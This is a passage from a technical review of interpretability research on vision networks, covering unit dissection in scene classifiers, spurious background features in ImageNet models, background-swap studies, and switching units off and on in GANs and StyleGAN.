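|---|---|
| Bedroom | Bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | Painting 81%, picture 58% |
| Amusement park | Carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | Bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

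The network can usually classify a bedroom correctly without the walls but not without the bed. It may still use the walls, despite the low figure for them. If the walls and the window carry similar evidence, the procedure can remove one with little effect because the other is still there. Removing single units has the same weakness when a network has redundant units. The experiment identifies objects that are enough for the right answer, but the network may also use others.

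Objects are good evidence for scenes because many scenes share them. In VGG-16, Bau and colleagues found that each class depends on its own combination of shared units. If a picture contains trees, a snow unit or a grass unit could distinguish a ski resort from a park. No single unit has to identify the scene. There are about 2.8 billion ways to choose four units out of 512, so 365 classes can easily share 512 units.

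### A ski resort that the network calls a bedroom

If the network recognizes a scene by its constituents, then fooling it should involve making it detect constituents that aren't there. Bau and colleagues tested this with an adversarial attack, an algorithm that alters a picture too slightly for people to see but enough to make the network misclassify it. They altered a photograph that VGG-16 had correctly classified as a ski resort until the network classified it as a bedroom.

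Among the four most important units for each of the two classes, the attack lowered activation in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees. It raised activation in units for beds, people's heads and sofas, at places in the picture where there was no bed, head or sofa. The altered picture still looks like a ski slope to us, but the network's last convolutional layer now contains the evidence for a bedroom.

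One picture might not be representative, so the team attacked 1,000 images, targeting various wrong classes. For each unit, they measured how much its peak activation rose or fell. The largest changes were in the units that ablation had ranked as most important to the original class and the target class.

This result is partly expected, because an attack has to change whatever the classifier's answer depends on. But the attack could have spread tiny changes over all 512 units, and it did not. The measure may favour units with large activations, because they can change by a large amount without changing much in proportion. Bau and colleagues also didn't test whether changing a few units alone is enough to switch the answer from ski resort to bedroom, which they could have done by copying those units' altered values into the original picture's activations.

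### How much of the airplane unit is about airplanes

The airplane unit of VGG-16, unit 150, is a less clear case. A scene classifier does not need to separate an airplane from the tarmac under it. Both appear in "runway" and "airfield" scenes, so a unit that responds to the two together would be just as useful for naming the scene.

The unit's IoU of 9.0% leaves a lot of room for other things. Its mask covers 1% of all pixels. If airplanes cover a share *c* of the pixels, in percent, the overlap *o* is

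$$o = \frac{0.09\,(1 + c)}{1.09}$$

Airplanes are unlikely to cover more than 1% of the pixels, since only five of the 365 classes, or 1.4% of the photographs, are related to aviation. If *c* = 1, the overlap is 0.17% of all pixels, and it shrinks as *c* gets smaller. So at least 83% of the unit's active area lies outside the regions that the segmentation model labels as airplane.

Some of this mismatch is unavoidable. If airplanes cover 0.3% of the pixels, 70% of a mask this size must fall outside them, even for a perfect unit. The coarse activation map and the segmentation model's errors add to the mismatch. We can't tell from the IoU whether the rest of the mask lies on sky, runways or things unrelated to flying.

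The unit's result on ImageNet doesn't settle this either, because a unit that responded partly to sky would also do fairly well. Many airplane photographs show open sky or a runway, and most photographs of other objects don't. A better test would compare airplanes with birds and kites in the sky, or erase the airplane and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues measured small fields of view in deep units, which suggests that surroundings matter little, but their method probably underestimates the influence of broad, uniform surroundings such as sky. They covered only one small patch of the picture at a time. A patch can hide an engine or a tail fin, but hiding the same amount of sky changes little because plenty of sky is left.

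More recent work traces how surroundings get into deep units. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier on pairs of pictures that differ only in one cue, such as the background behind a bird. At each layer they compared the activations and calculated what share of the difference still lay where the cue was:

$$L = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cue}} \lVert h^{+}(p) - h^{-}(p) \rVert}{\sum_{p} \lVert h^{+}(p) - h^{-}(p) \rVert}$$

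Here *h*<sup>+</sup>(*p*) is the list of all units' activations at position *p* for the picture with the cue, and *h*<sup>−</sup>(*p*) is the same list for the picture without it. An *L* near 1 means the cue affected only its own part of the map.

They also replaced the activations at the cue's positions with those from the picture without the cue, and measured how far the class score moved towards its cue-free value. For some layers after *L* fell, the replacement still undid most of the cue's effect. In deeper layers it no longer did, because the cue had already affected activations at other positions.

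The activations at an airplane's position in a deep layer can therefore depend on the runway around it. Wang and Lu compared all the units of a layer together, so we can't tell from their measurements which units mix object and surroundings, or by how much. The mixing is also consistent with how two units changed in the 2017 dissection work, where they first matched roads and later matched cars and airplanes.

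### Asking people whether a unit follows the object

In object classifiers, the object is easier to distinguish from its surroundings, because the class name refers to the object. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had people judge whether individual units responded to the object or its surroundings. They used the 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, averaging each unit's map into a single number. They had trained this network to resist adversarial attacks, because units in such networks tend to be easier to interpret.

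For each class, they looked for the units that contributed most to its score. The importance of unit *j* for class *i* is

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

where *r̄* is the unit's mean activation over the pictures that the network assigns to the class and *w* is the weight from the unit to the class score. Singla and Feizi kept the top five units for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 pairs of class and unit.

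Five crowd workers judged each pair of class and unit. They saw the five pictures that activated the unit most within that class, heatmaps of the active regions, and versions of the pictures edited to activate the unit even more. The edits helped when the heatmap was ambiguous. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the edited picture showed that the unit responded to the wires. The workers then decided whether the unit highlighted the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, the researchers called the unit spurious for that class. Otherwise, they called it core.

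The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs (14%) to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one such unit. In at least 19 classes, the most important unit was spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. The researchers had picked classes on which several networks did especially well or especially badly, but the share of spurious pairs was similar in the rest of ImageNet. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) covered the other 768 classes and found 468 spurious pairs out of 3,840 (12%).

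A unit is labeled "core" or "spurious" relative to a particular class. One unit for tree branches is spurious for both the titi, a monkey, and the junco, a bird. A unit for food is presumably core for "ice cream" but spurious for "plate".

Singla and Feizi measured how much a class depends on its surroundings by adding noise to the regions that a unit highlights. They used noise instead of black patches, which would look unlike anything in the training data. The clearest case is "drake", the male duck, which an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised in 95.4% of the test pictures. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, or 27 of the 65 pictures tested per unit. Noise on the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points, or three pictures.

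For 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. High accuracy on clean pictures did not prevent large drops. The network recognised every triumphal arch and every ostrich without noise, but only about 40% of the arches and almost none of the ostriches when strong noise was added to their surroundings.

The 65 pictures in each test were the ones that activated the unit most, so the duck pictures were probably the ones in the class with the most water. Part of the drop could also come from the noise itself, which creates a new texture on smooth surfaces but is less noticeable on feathers. The researchers found similar trends when they matched the overall strength of the noise, which helps with differences in size but not in texture. The test also changes the picture rather than the unit. The researchers used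 a water unit in one network to choose where to put the noise, then measured the damage in another network.

### Surroundings that are enough on their own

A network that uses water as evidence for a duck isn't necessarily making a mistake, since people use surroundings too. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore call a spurious feature harmful only if it is enough to make the network predict the class when the object isn't there.

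They searched for such features in directions rather than single units. For each ImageNet class, they split the score into a constant and a sum of contributions:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

Each *α* belongs to one direction along which the pictures of class *k* vary. For example, one direction for "hummingbird" is active on the red bird feeders in 15% of the class's training pictures. A researcher looked at the ten most promising directions for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours, and a colleague checked the results. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

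The researchers then collected real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. Four networks classified bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Two of the pictures showed bees on the feeder, and the networks still classified them as "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish this from a second kind of error, which involves a feature that two classes share. Jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often in those of fireboats, so networks label many fountains "fireboat". Ordinary test accuracy reveals only the fountain error, because the test set includes fountains but no pictures of empty feeders.

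For a larger test, the team built a dataset of 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. They scored each network by how reliably it gives a class a higher probability for a real picture of the class than for a picture with only the feature. A perfect network scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet scored 0.803. The same design scored 0.910 when first trained on a larger set of 21,000 classes, which has separate labels for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. These scores are useful for comparing networks but are a poor guide to how often errors happen in practice, because the team kept only photographs that had already fooled at least two of four networks.

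### Swapped backgrounds and unfamiliar places

Other studies change what surrounds the object instead of examining units. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, give the well-known example of a commercial image tagger that recognised cows in an alpine pasture but not on a beach. Their main, more systematic evidence comes from 57,868 pictures taken by 20 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the camera locations and tested it on pictures from those ten and from nine new ones. The new locations were in the same region, and the 15 kinds of animal were the same.

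The network got 19% of the pictures wrong at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal, which removed most of the background, cut these errors to 8% and 20%. The gap nearly halved, from 22 percentage points to 12, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Some of the remaining gap must come from things that cropping doesn't remove, such as lighting, camera type and the bit of background left around the animal. Researchers still use these pictures. *WildIng* (2026), for example, combines them with photographs from the Serengeti to test how well models work on pictures from a different continent.

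In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as "bird" and "vehicle", cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Pasting itself lowered the accuracy of the most accurate ImageNet network they tested from 96.8% to 85.4%, even when the new background came from the object's own class, so they used 85.4% as the baseline. With backgrounds from random classes, accuracy fell to 77.6%, a further drop of 7.8 points due to the misleading backgrounds.

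For 87.5% of the objects, a search through thousands of backgrounds found at least one that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This figure is high partly because there were so many backgrounds to choose from. It is more telling that a single insect background made the network label up to 52% of the non-insect objects "insect".

All of these backgrounds either fit the object or don't. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, made the mismatch a matter of degree. They removed the object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the hole, and inserted objects from 918 classes. To measure how far an object is from a background's original class, they used the weights that lead to each class score in ten trained classifiers. Two classes are close if their weights point in similar directions:

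$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert u_j \rVert}$$

Here *u* is the list of weights for a class. The researchers rescaled these distances, averaged them over the ten classifiers and ranked all classes by their distance from each background.

All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance grew. They included convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures. The decline doesn't appear with every kind of distance. Distances based on word meanings or on a dictionary's hierarchy of concepts gave different curves, so the result concerns what a classifier treats as related rather than what is related in meaning.

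| Study | Comparison | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Beery and colleagues, whole pictures | Familiar and new camera locations | 22 points |
| Beery and colleagues, cropped animals | Familiar and new camera locations | 11 points |
| Xiao and colleagues, ImageNet networks | Background from the same class and from a random class | 6 to 14 points |
| Bersch and colleagues, 35 models | Most similar and most distant backgrounds | 9 to 19 points |

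The rows use different pictures and different numbers of classes, so comparing them can't show whether models have improved or got worse. The six models that Bersch and colleagues use as their main examples all date from 2021 or earlier. Their study is good evidence that the problem is common to many designs, but weak evidence about image models released in 2025 and 2026.

On most backgrounds, accuracy fell as the inserted object became less related to the scene, but on a smaller group it rose, a difference that the averages obscure. The falls occurred mostly with nature scenes, and the rises more often with rooms and other human surroundings. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations. An unrelated object may also stand out, and the network may have fewer similar classes to confuse it with.

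### When context helps

The same studies show that surroundings carry information. When Bersch and colleagues placed objects on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds, which contain nothing to mislead the network, accuracy was still 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. When they showed only the background, six models named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

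How much weight should a network give to snow? If the look of the object *o* and the surroundings *s* are independent within each class, the odds between classes *k* and *j* are

$$\frac{P(k \mid o, s)}{P(j \mid o, s)} = \frac{P(k)}{P(j)} \cdot \frac{P(o \mid k)}{P(o \mid j)} \cdot \frac{P(s \mid k)}{P(s \mid j)}$$

Context should determine a classifier's answer only when the object itself is ambiguous. Suppose that snow appears in 90% of snowmobile pictures and 3% of golf cart pictures, and that both vehicles are equally common. Snow then multiplies the odds of a snowmobile by 30. If the vehicle in a snowy picture is a blur that could equally be either, "snowmobile" is the right guess and will be correct 97% of the time. If the vehicle's shape favours "golf cart" by 1,000 to 1, the network should still answer "golf cart" despite the snow, at odds of about 33 to 1.

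By this standard, classifying bees on a feeder as "hummingbird" is an error, because the bees are visible. But the training data contributed to it. In ImageNet, this kind of feeder appears only in pictures labelled "hummingbird", so *P*(*s* | *j*) for the feeder is zero in every other class, and nothing in these pictures trains a network to treat a feeder as less than proof of that label. Neuhaus and colleagues reach a similar view of the data's role, because networks with quite different designs share the same spurious features.

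The camera traps show that relying on context can also fail when the location changes. A bush in front of one camera may be excellent evidence for bobcats at that location and worthless everywhere else. The network's estimate of the odds was right for the training pictures and for test pictures from the same camera, and it became wrong only when the camera changed. Whether relying on context is an error therefore depends partly on where people use the network, and no measurement inside the network can show where that will be.

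### Taking context out of the network

If a unit responds to feeders and pushes the answer towards "hummingbird", the obvious repair is to switch it off. None of the studies above reports this experiment for a single context unit, with the errors it removes set against the correct answers it costs. The nearest measured case is SpuFix, a correction by Neuhaus and colleagues that acts on a direction. It subtracts the feature's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive:

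$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\}$$

*S*<sub>k</sub> is the set of spurious directions for the class. The network needs no retraining. To transfer the correction to another network, the researchers look for the direction in that network that varies most closely with the original one.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet, before and after | Score on pictures with only the spurious feature, before and after |
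|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks | 57.4%, 56.8% | 0.630, 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8%, 84.8% | 0.803, 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1%, 87.1% | 0.882, 0.907 |
| ViT-B, first trained on 21,000 classes | 86.0%, 85.9% | 0.917, 0.925 |
| EVA-G/14 | 89.8%, 89.8% | 0.919, 0.925 |

The correction takes little compute, but most of the dependence remains. It closes 36% of the distance to a perfect score in the ResNet-50, where the researchers found the directions, and between 7% and 21% in the other four networks.

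The ResNet-50's accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points, a net loss of about 300 correct answers on ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures. Neuhaus and colleagues regard this as rather a good sign, because several of the new errors are in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", where the object is often outside the cropped test picture and the network could only have guessed it from the ice rink or the gymnasium. We find this argument convincing if the network's job is to report what is in the picture, but someone sorting sports photographs would have preferred the guess.

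Zeroing a whole unit would probably do more harm than SpuFix. SpuFix changes the score of one class, and only when the feature raises it, whereas a unit set to zero is missing for all 1,000 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues point out, in discussing the earlier labels, that a network with 2,048 units for 1,000 classes has some units that are core for one class and spurious for another. Removing a water unit to repair "drake" could damage any class that properly depends on water. A result from VGG-16 suggests this can happen: removing 20 units for ski resorts also lost correct answers in other classes. Bau and colleagues found that removing the units least important to a class can raise accuracy on that class, but they measured only how well the network told that class from all the rest.

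Ablation in a late layer may also remove too little of a cue's influence. If Wang and Lu are right that this influence spreads to other positions before the last layers, some of it has probably reached other units too, and these would still push the output towards the same class after the snow or water unit is switched off. Wang and Lu argue for intervening at an earlier layer, chosen separately for each image.

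Changing the training data has a stronger effect than any of these corrections. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, so the background carried no information about the label. This network was more accurate than one trained on the original pictures, by 17.3 points on random backgrounds and by 22.3 points on backgrounds that always came from a particular wrong class. This network was less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the surroundings would have helped.

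Bersch and colleagues tried to strengthen the object instead of weakening the context. In a vision transformer, they read off which class each patch of the picture indicated. Most of the accuracy lost on distant backgrounds came from pictures in which few patches indicated the right class, but in others many patches did and the final answer was still wrong. Using the patches to re-rank the network's best guesses raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points and recovered 9.4 of these lost answers for every correct answer it broke. They measured this on the same pictures they had used to design the method, so the gain on new pictures may be smaller.

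## Switching units off and on in an image generator

A unit that matches trees may do nothing to produce them, because other units could be producing the trees in the same places. To test this, researchers switch the unit off and check whether the trees remain. In a classifier, switching a unit off can only change the answer, but a generator outputs a picture, so we can see what changed and where.

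### Measuring the effect of a set of units

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues cut the generator in two at a chosen layer. The first part turns the random vector *z* into the layer's activations, *r* = *h*(*z*), and the second turns the activations into the picture, *x* = *f*(*r*). The researchers then choose a set of units *U* and a set of positions *P*, and overwrite the activations there:

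$$x_a = f(0,\; r_{\text{rest}}) \qquad\qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\text{rest}})$$

In the ablated picture, *x*<sub>a</sub>, the chosen activations are zero. In the picture with the insertion, *x*<sub>i</sub>, they have a high fixed value, *k*. All other activations in the layer, *r*<sub>rest</sub>, stay the same. Both pictures come from the same random vector, so any difference between them is due to the chosen units.

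By this definition, a set of units causes trees if trees appear in *x*<sub>i</sub> and disappear from *x*<sub>a</sub>. To measure this over many pictures, the researchers run the segmentation model on both versions and subtract. The result is the average causal effect of the units *U* on the concept *c*:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\big[s_c(x_i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\big[s_c(x_a)\big]$$

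Here *s*<sub>c</sub> marks the pixels that show the concept, and 𝔼 is the average over random vectors and positions. Bau and colleagues also divide by the concept's usual share of the pixels so they can compare rare objects, such as doors, with common ones.

For example, suppose trees normally cover 20% of the pixels. Forcing some units on raises this to 30%, and forcing them off lowers it to 10%. The effect is 20 percentage points, or 1.0 after dividing by the normal 20%. A different set of units might raise the share to 40% when on and leave it at 20% when off, which would give the same score even though switching them off does nothing. Measuring how much the generator relies on a set of units therefore requires the share of pixels that ablation removes, which Bau and colleagues report for the objects they try to erase.

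### Finding a set that works

Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they looked for sets of 20. A layer of 512 units has about 4 × 10<sup>35</sup> such sets, far too many to try. Instead, they gave each unit a strength *α* between 0 and 1 and adjusted all 512 strengths together. A strength of 1 forces the unit fully, a strength of 0 leaves it alone, and anything in between forces it partway:

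$$r_u^{\text{off}} = (1-\alpha_u)\, r_u \qquad\qquad r_u^{\text{on}} = \alpha_u k_u + (1-\alpha_u)\, r_u$$

If a unit has an activation of 4, a forced value of 10 and a strength of 0.5, its activation becomes 2 in the ablated picture and 7 in the picture with the insertion. Because the strengths can change gradually, the researchers can improve them by gradient descent, the same method that trains the network. They look for

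$$\alpha^{*} = \arg\min_{\alpha}\big(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\big)$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect, the second penalises large strengths, and the constant *λ* sets the balance between them. The search takes its starting strengths from the dissection results. The unit with the highest IoU for the concept starts at 1, and every other unit starts lower in proportion to its own IoU. At the end, the researchers keep the 20 highest strengths and set the rest to zero, because this kind of penalty shrinks strengths but rarely makes them exactly zero.

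The search also needs positions where changing the units can affect the concept. In church pictures, most of the sky and grass won't produce a door whatever the units do. Bau and colleagues therefore drew half of the positions from places that already show the concept, and half from places that don't but would if every unit there had its forced value. When they measured the final effect, they sampled positions evenly over the whole picture.

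Each unit's forced value for a concept is the unit's average activation at positions where the concept appears, with more weight on positions that the concept covers more fully. Setting all 512 units to these values at one position tends to produce the object strongly, and the search identifies which units matter.

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues dropped the search and took the 20 units with the highest IoU for the concept. To force a unit on, they set it to the same top-1% threshold that they used for dissection, which doesn't depend on the concept. This simpler method may well find a less effective set, because it ignores the units' effects on the image. But it is a fairer test of the labels. If switching off units chosen only for their overlap with trees removes trees from the image, then overlap was a useful guide to what those units do.

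### Removing half the trees

The tree experiment used a generator trained on 1.26 million photographs of churches. Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of layer 4 by their IoU with trees and switched off the top 20, about 4% of the layer. This reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 random pictures. Trees became fewer and smaller, while buildings stayed the same and the pictures looked about as realistic as before. Switching off larger sets removed more trees.

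There are several possible reasons why nearly half the tree pixels remain. Twenty units may be too few. In the living room generator, 65 units of layer 4 match sofas, and if the church generator has a similar number of tree units, most of them are still on. Units that match trees only weakly may together contribute a lot. Some of the 20 could be active on trees without producing them, so switching those off would have no effect. Later layers may partly restore a tree from what is left around it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that the 20 units are an important part, though not all, of how the generator makes trees.

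Removing twenty units did more damage in VGG-16, leaving the network barely able to tell ski resorts from other scenes. But the researchers had chosen those units by how much damage removing each one did, rather than by their overlap with snow or mountains. How much disappears also depends on the object. Tables in generated conference rooms, for example, hardly disappear.

When the trees disappeared, the walls and windows behind them came into view. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had computed more of the building than the picture shows. They may be right, but layer 4 has only 8 by 8 positions, and the 11 layers after it could instead extend the neighbouring wall into the gap once the tree signal is gone. In that case, the original computation never included the hidden wall. To check, one could test whether, before the ablation, layer 4's activations at the tree's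 position already indicate what is behind it.

### Why one window unit is not enough

Unit 314, the kitchen generator's window unit, predicts large windows with 78.2% accuracy, so it is wrong on about 349 of the 1,600 test kitchens. These errors help explain why researchers switch off units in groups.

In some of these errors, the picture shows a kitchen with a large window, but the unit is inactive. Switching the unit off couldn't remove the window, because the unit is already off, so other units must be producing it. The opposite error, where the unit is active but there is no large window, is less informative. The comparison group included kitchens with windows that cover up to 5% of the picture, so the unit may have been contributing to a small window.

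### Repairing flawed pictures

Generated pictures sometimes have obvious faults, such as smears or distorted objects, which researchers call artifacts. Bau and colleagues treated artifacts as another kind of object and looked for the units responsible for them. For each of the 512 units in layer 4, they looked at the ten pictures out of 1,000 that activated it most, and flagged the unit if these pictures had noticeable artifacts. They found 20 such units in about ten minutes, then switched them all off.

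To measure the result, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A classifier first turns every picture into a list of numbers. The FID then compares the averages *μ* and the covariances *Σ* of these lists for the real pictures (*r*) and the generated ones (*g*):

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

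A lower FID means the generated pictures, as a group, are more like real ones. The researchers compared 10,000 generated pictures with 50,000 photographs. They also showed crowd workers the original and modified versions of 1,000 pictures per method and asked whether the modified version looked more realistic.

| Generator | FID | Modified picture preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 43.16 | – |
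| 20 artifact units off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The comparison with random units shows that the gain depends on which 20 units are switched off. It also makes it less likely that the tree result comes merely from removing 4% of a layer.

However, the researchers chose the 10,000 test pictures because the artifact units were highly active in them. Switching these units off changes nothing in a picture where they are inactive, so the average picture improves by less than the table shows. We therefore don't think the figures support the claim in *GAN Dissection* that this simple change beats state-of-the-art GANs.

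*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short version of the work, gives different figures, with FID falling from 52.87 before the repair to 32.11 after it and 79.0% of judgements favouring the repaired pictures. The relative fall in FID is similar, at 39% compared with 37% in the full paper.

Bau and colleagues also tried to find artifact units automatically. They generated 200,000 pictures and, for each unit, calculated the FID of the 10,000 that activated it most. Of the 20 units with the highest FIDs, ten were among the 20 flagged by hand, so precision and recall are both 50%. Picking units at random would find fewer than one on average. A high FID doesn't always indicate a fault, because the pictures that most activate a unit for an unusual but well-drawn object also differ from the average photograph.

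### Later attempts at repair

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found that in a generator of church pictures, the unit with the fifth-worst FID out of 512 is most active in pictures that look natural. The discriminator is also an unreliable way to identify flawed pictures, because its scores for flawed and normal pictures overlap.

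The team instead labelled 2,000 generated pictures as flawed or normal and trained a classifier on them. They used a heatmap method to find the regions that led to a picture being classified as flawed. They then scored each unit by its average IoU with these regions, treating "flaw" as a concept in network dissection, and switched off the units with the highest scores.

Their best results came from a gentler method. Instead of setting units to zero in one layer, they turned them down in several early layers in succession:

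$$a_u \leftarrow \lambda\,(1 - d_u)\, a_u$$

Here *d*<sub>u</sub> is the unit's flaw score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *λ* is 0.9. A unit with a score of 0.5 keeps 45% of its activation, and a unit with a score of 1 keeps none. The table shows the FID for 1,000 flawed pictures from each of three Progressive GANs. These values are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the FID depends on the number of pictures used to compute it.

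| | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed pictures, no repair | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units off | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units chosen by FID off | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units chosen by flaw score off | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Units turned down in several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal pictures | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

Choosing units by FID, the automatic method from *GAN Dissection*, improved churches and bedrooms but produced worse faces than switching off random units. The gentler method closed 94% of the gap between flawed and normal churches, but only 23% of the gap for faces. People saw less difference between the datasets, relabelling 53% of the repaired faces, 54.5% of the churches and 47% of the bedrooms as normal.

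Switching off more units does not solve this. As Tousi and colleagues increased the number, a stain in the corner of one church picture shrank, but the trees and the church itself got worse. Even a well-chosen set can have side effects. In some portraits, repairing a faulty background also removed the person's glasses. The choice of units matters more than the number. Switching off the 20 top-ranked units failed to fix one kind of faulty texture, but switching off 15 units picked by hand for that fault worked.

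Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, looked for flaws in generated images without using labels, real photographs or a second network. They noticed that activations in flawed regions are often high only for a narrow range of random vectors, so a small change to the vector makes them vanish. Activations behind well-drawn features, such as a mouth, persist over a wide range. They measured how sharply each activation falls as the vector changes and used the total to flag likely flaws.

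In all seven generators tested, the pictures with the strongest warning signs scored lower than random pictures on a measure of realism that compares each picture with real ones, though for the horse generator the difference was no larger than the usual variation between random samples. The method seems to be better at finding flawed pictures than at fixing them. Turning down 100 units raised the realism score in five of the seven generators but lowered it for the Progressive GANs that make bedrooms and churches.

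### Painting with units

Bau and colleagues built a painting program that lets a person add or remove objects in a picture by switching units on and off. Its palette has concepts such as trees, doors and domes instead of colours, and each concept stands for the 20 units that match it best. The program switches those units on where the user paints and sets them to zero where the user erases. The generator's remaining layers then turn the changed activations into a new picture.

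In one example, a user paints a dome over the steeple of a church, and the generator produces a dome that fits the building. The user doesn't have to choose its colour, outline or shading, but can't control them directly either. If the program changes layer 4, as in the tree experiment, each position corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in a picture 256 pixels wide, so the brush can't place a single window pane. Some strokes have no effect, such as a door painted in the sky.

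### One control for each channel in StyleGAN

Later generators have a built-in control for individual units. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, describe how it works in StyleGAN, a successor to Progressive GAN. A small network first converts the random vector into a second list of numbers, and each layer of the generator converts this list into style parameters for its channels. The original StyleGAN standardises each channel and then rescales and shifts it:

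$$a'_u(p) = s_u\,\frac{a_u(p) - \mu_u}{\sigma_u} + b_u$$

Here *μ*<sub>u</sub> and *σ*<sub>u</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation map, and *s*<sub>u</sub> and *b*<sub>u</sub> are its style parameters. StyleGAN2 moves the standardising step into the convolution and has only one style parameter per channel, which scales the unit's activation.

*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) studied the effect of changing only one of these parameters. Unlike insertion or painting, this affects the unit at every position. The change doesn't specify where the hair is, so if only the hair changes, the unit matters only for the hair.

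They first looked for units with a local effect. For each parameter, they calculated how much a slight change to it would alter each region of the picture. They then compared the most affected regions with the areas that a segmentation model had marked as hair, mouth and so on. A unit counted as local if the same kind of area was the most affected in most of 1,000 pictures, and at least twice as often as any other kind. This test measures effects from the start, whereas network dissection measures overlap first and then needs an intervention to measure effects.

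| StyleGAN2 trained on | Channels with a style parameter | Channels with a local effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (31%) |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15%) |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (8%) |

The shares for the three generators are not strictly comparable, because the face pictures needed a different segmentation model with its own list of areas. Most of the local channels are in the middle layers, where the object units of Progressive GANs are also concentrated. Another 3,040 parameters in the face generator control the conversion to red, green and blue, and none of them has a local effect.

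Separate channels control whether an ear is visible, its shape and whether it has an earring. But not every channel with a local effect controls something meaningful. Among the ten most local channels for each part of a portrait, the researchers judged that between four and ten controlled something they could name. They describe this judgement as subjective.

Wu and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an attribute such as grey hair and looking for a channel that controls it. They took 1,000 generated portraits that clearly had the attribute and calculated how far each channel's style parameter was from its usual value. They ranked the channels by the average of this difference divided by its spread, so channels that were consistently unusual in these portraits ranked high. Then they changed the 30 top-ranked channels one at a time and looked at the results.

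Of 26 attributes, 16, including smiling, lipstick, glasses and grey hair, had at least one channel that controlled them without obvious side effects. For 14 of the 16, the top-ranked channel did this. Some labels describe only part of what a channel does. For example, the same channel controls both black and blond hair, presumably when turned in opposite directions, which a label based on a unit's top images could easily miss.

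The other ten attributes, among them "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", had no such channel. Some of them probably depend on a combination of channels. Wrinkles, grey hair and glasses are all related to age but have separate channels, so making a face look younger means changing several at once. But the search also missed the channels for "arched eyebrows" and "bushy eyebrows", although the search for local effects had found one for each.

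To check for side effects, Wu and colleagues measured how much the scores of other attribute classifiers changed when they altered gender, grey hair or lipstick by a fixed amount. Adjusting a single channel changed the other attributes less than either of two earlier methods did, both of which alter many channels together. The researchers used the change in each score rather than the score itself because the classifiers are biased. The lipstick classifier, for instance, may fail to detect lipstick on a man.

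Editing a real photograph is harder because it first requires finding style parameters that reproduce the photograph. Fitting every parameter freely gave the closest copies, but changing a channel afterwards often produced unnatural results, apparently because the fit had used combinations of values that the generator never produces by itself. Wu and colleagues got better results by training a network to estimate the parameters and then adjusting its estimates only slightly.

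### Neurons in diffusion models

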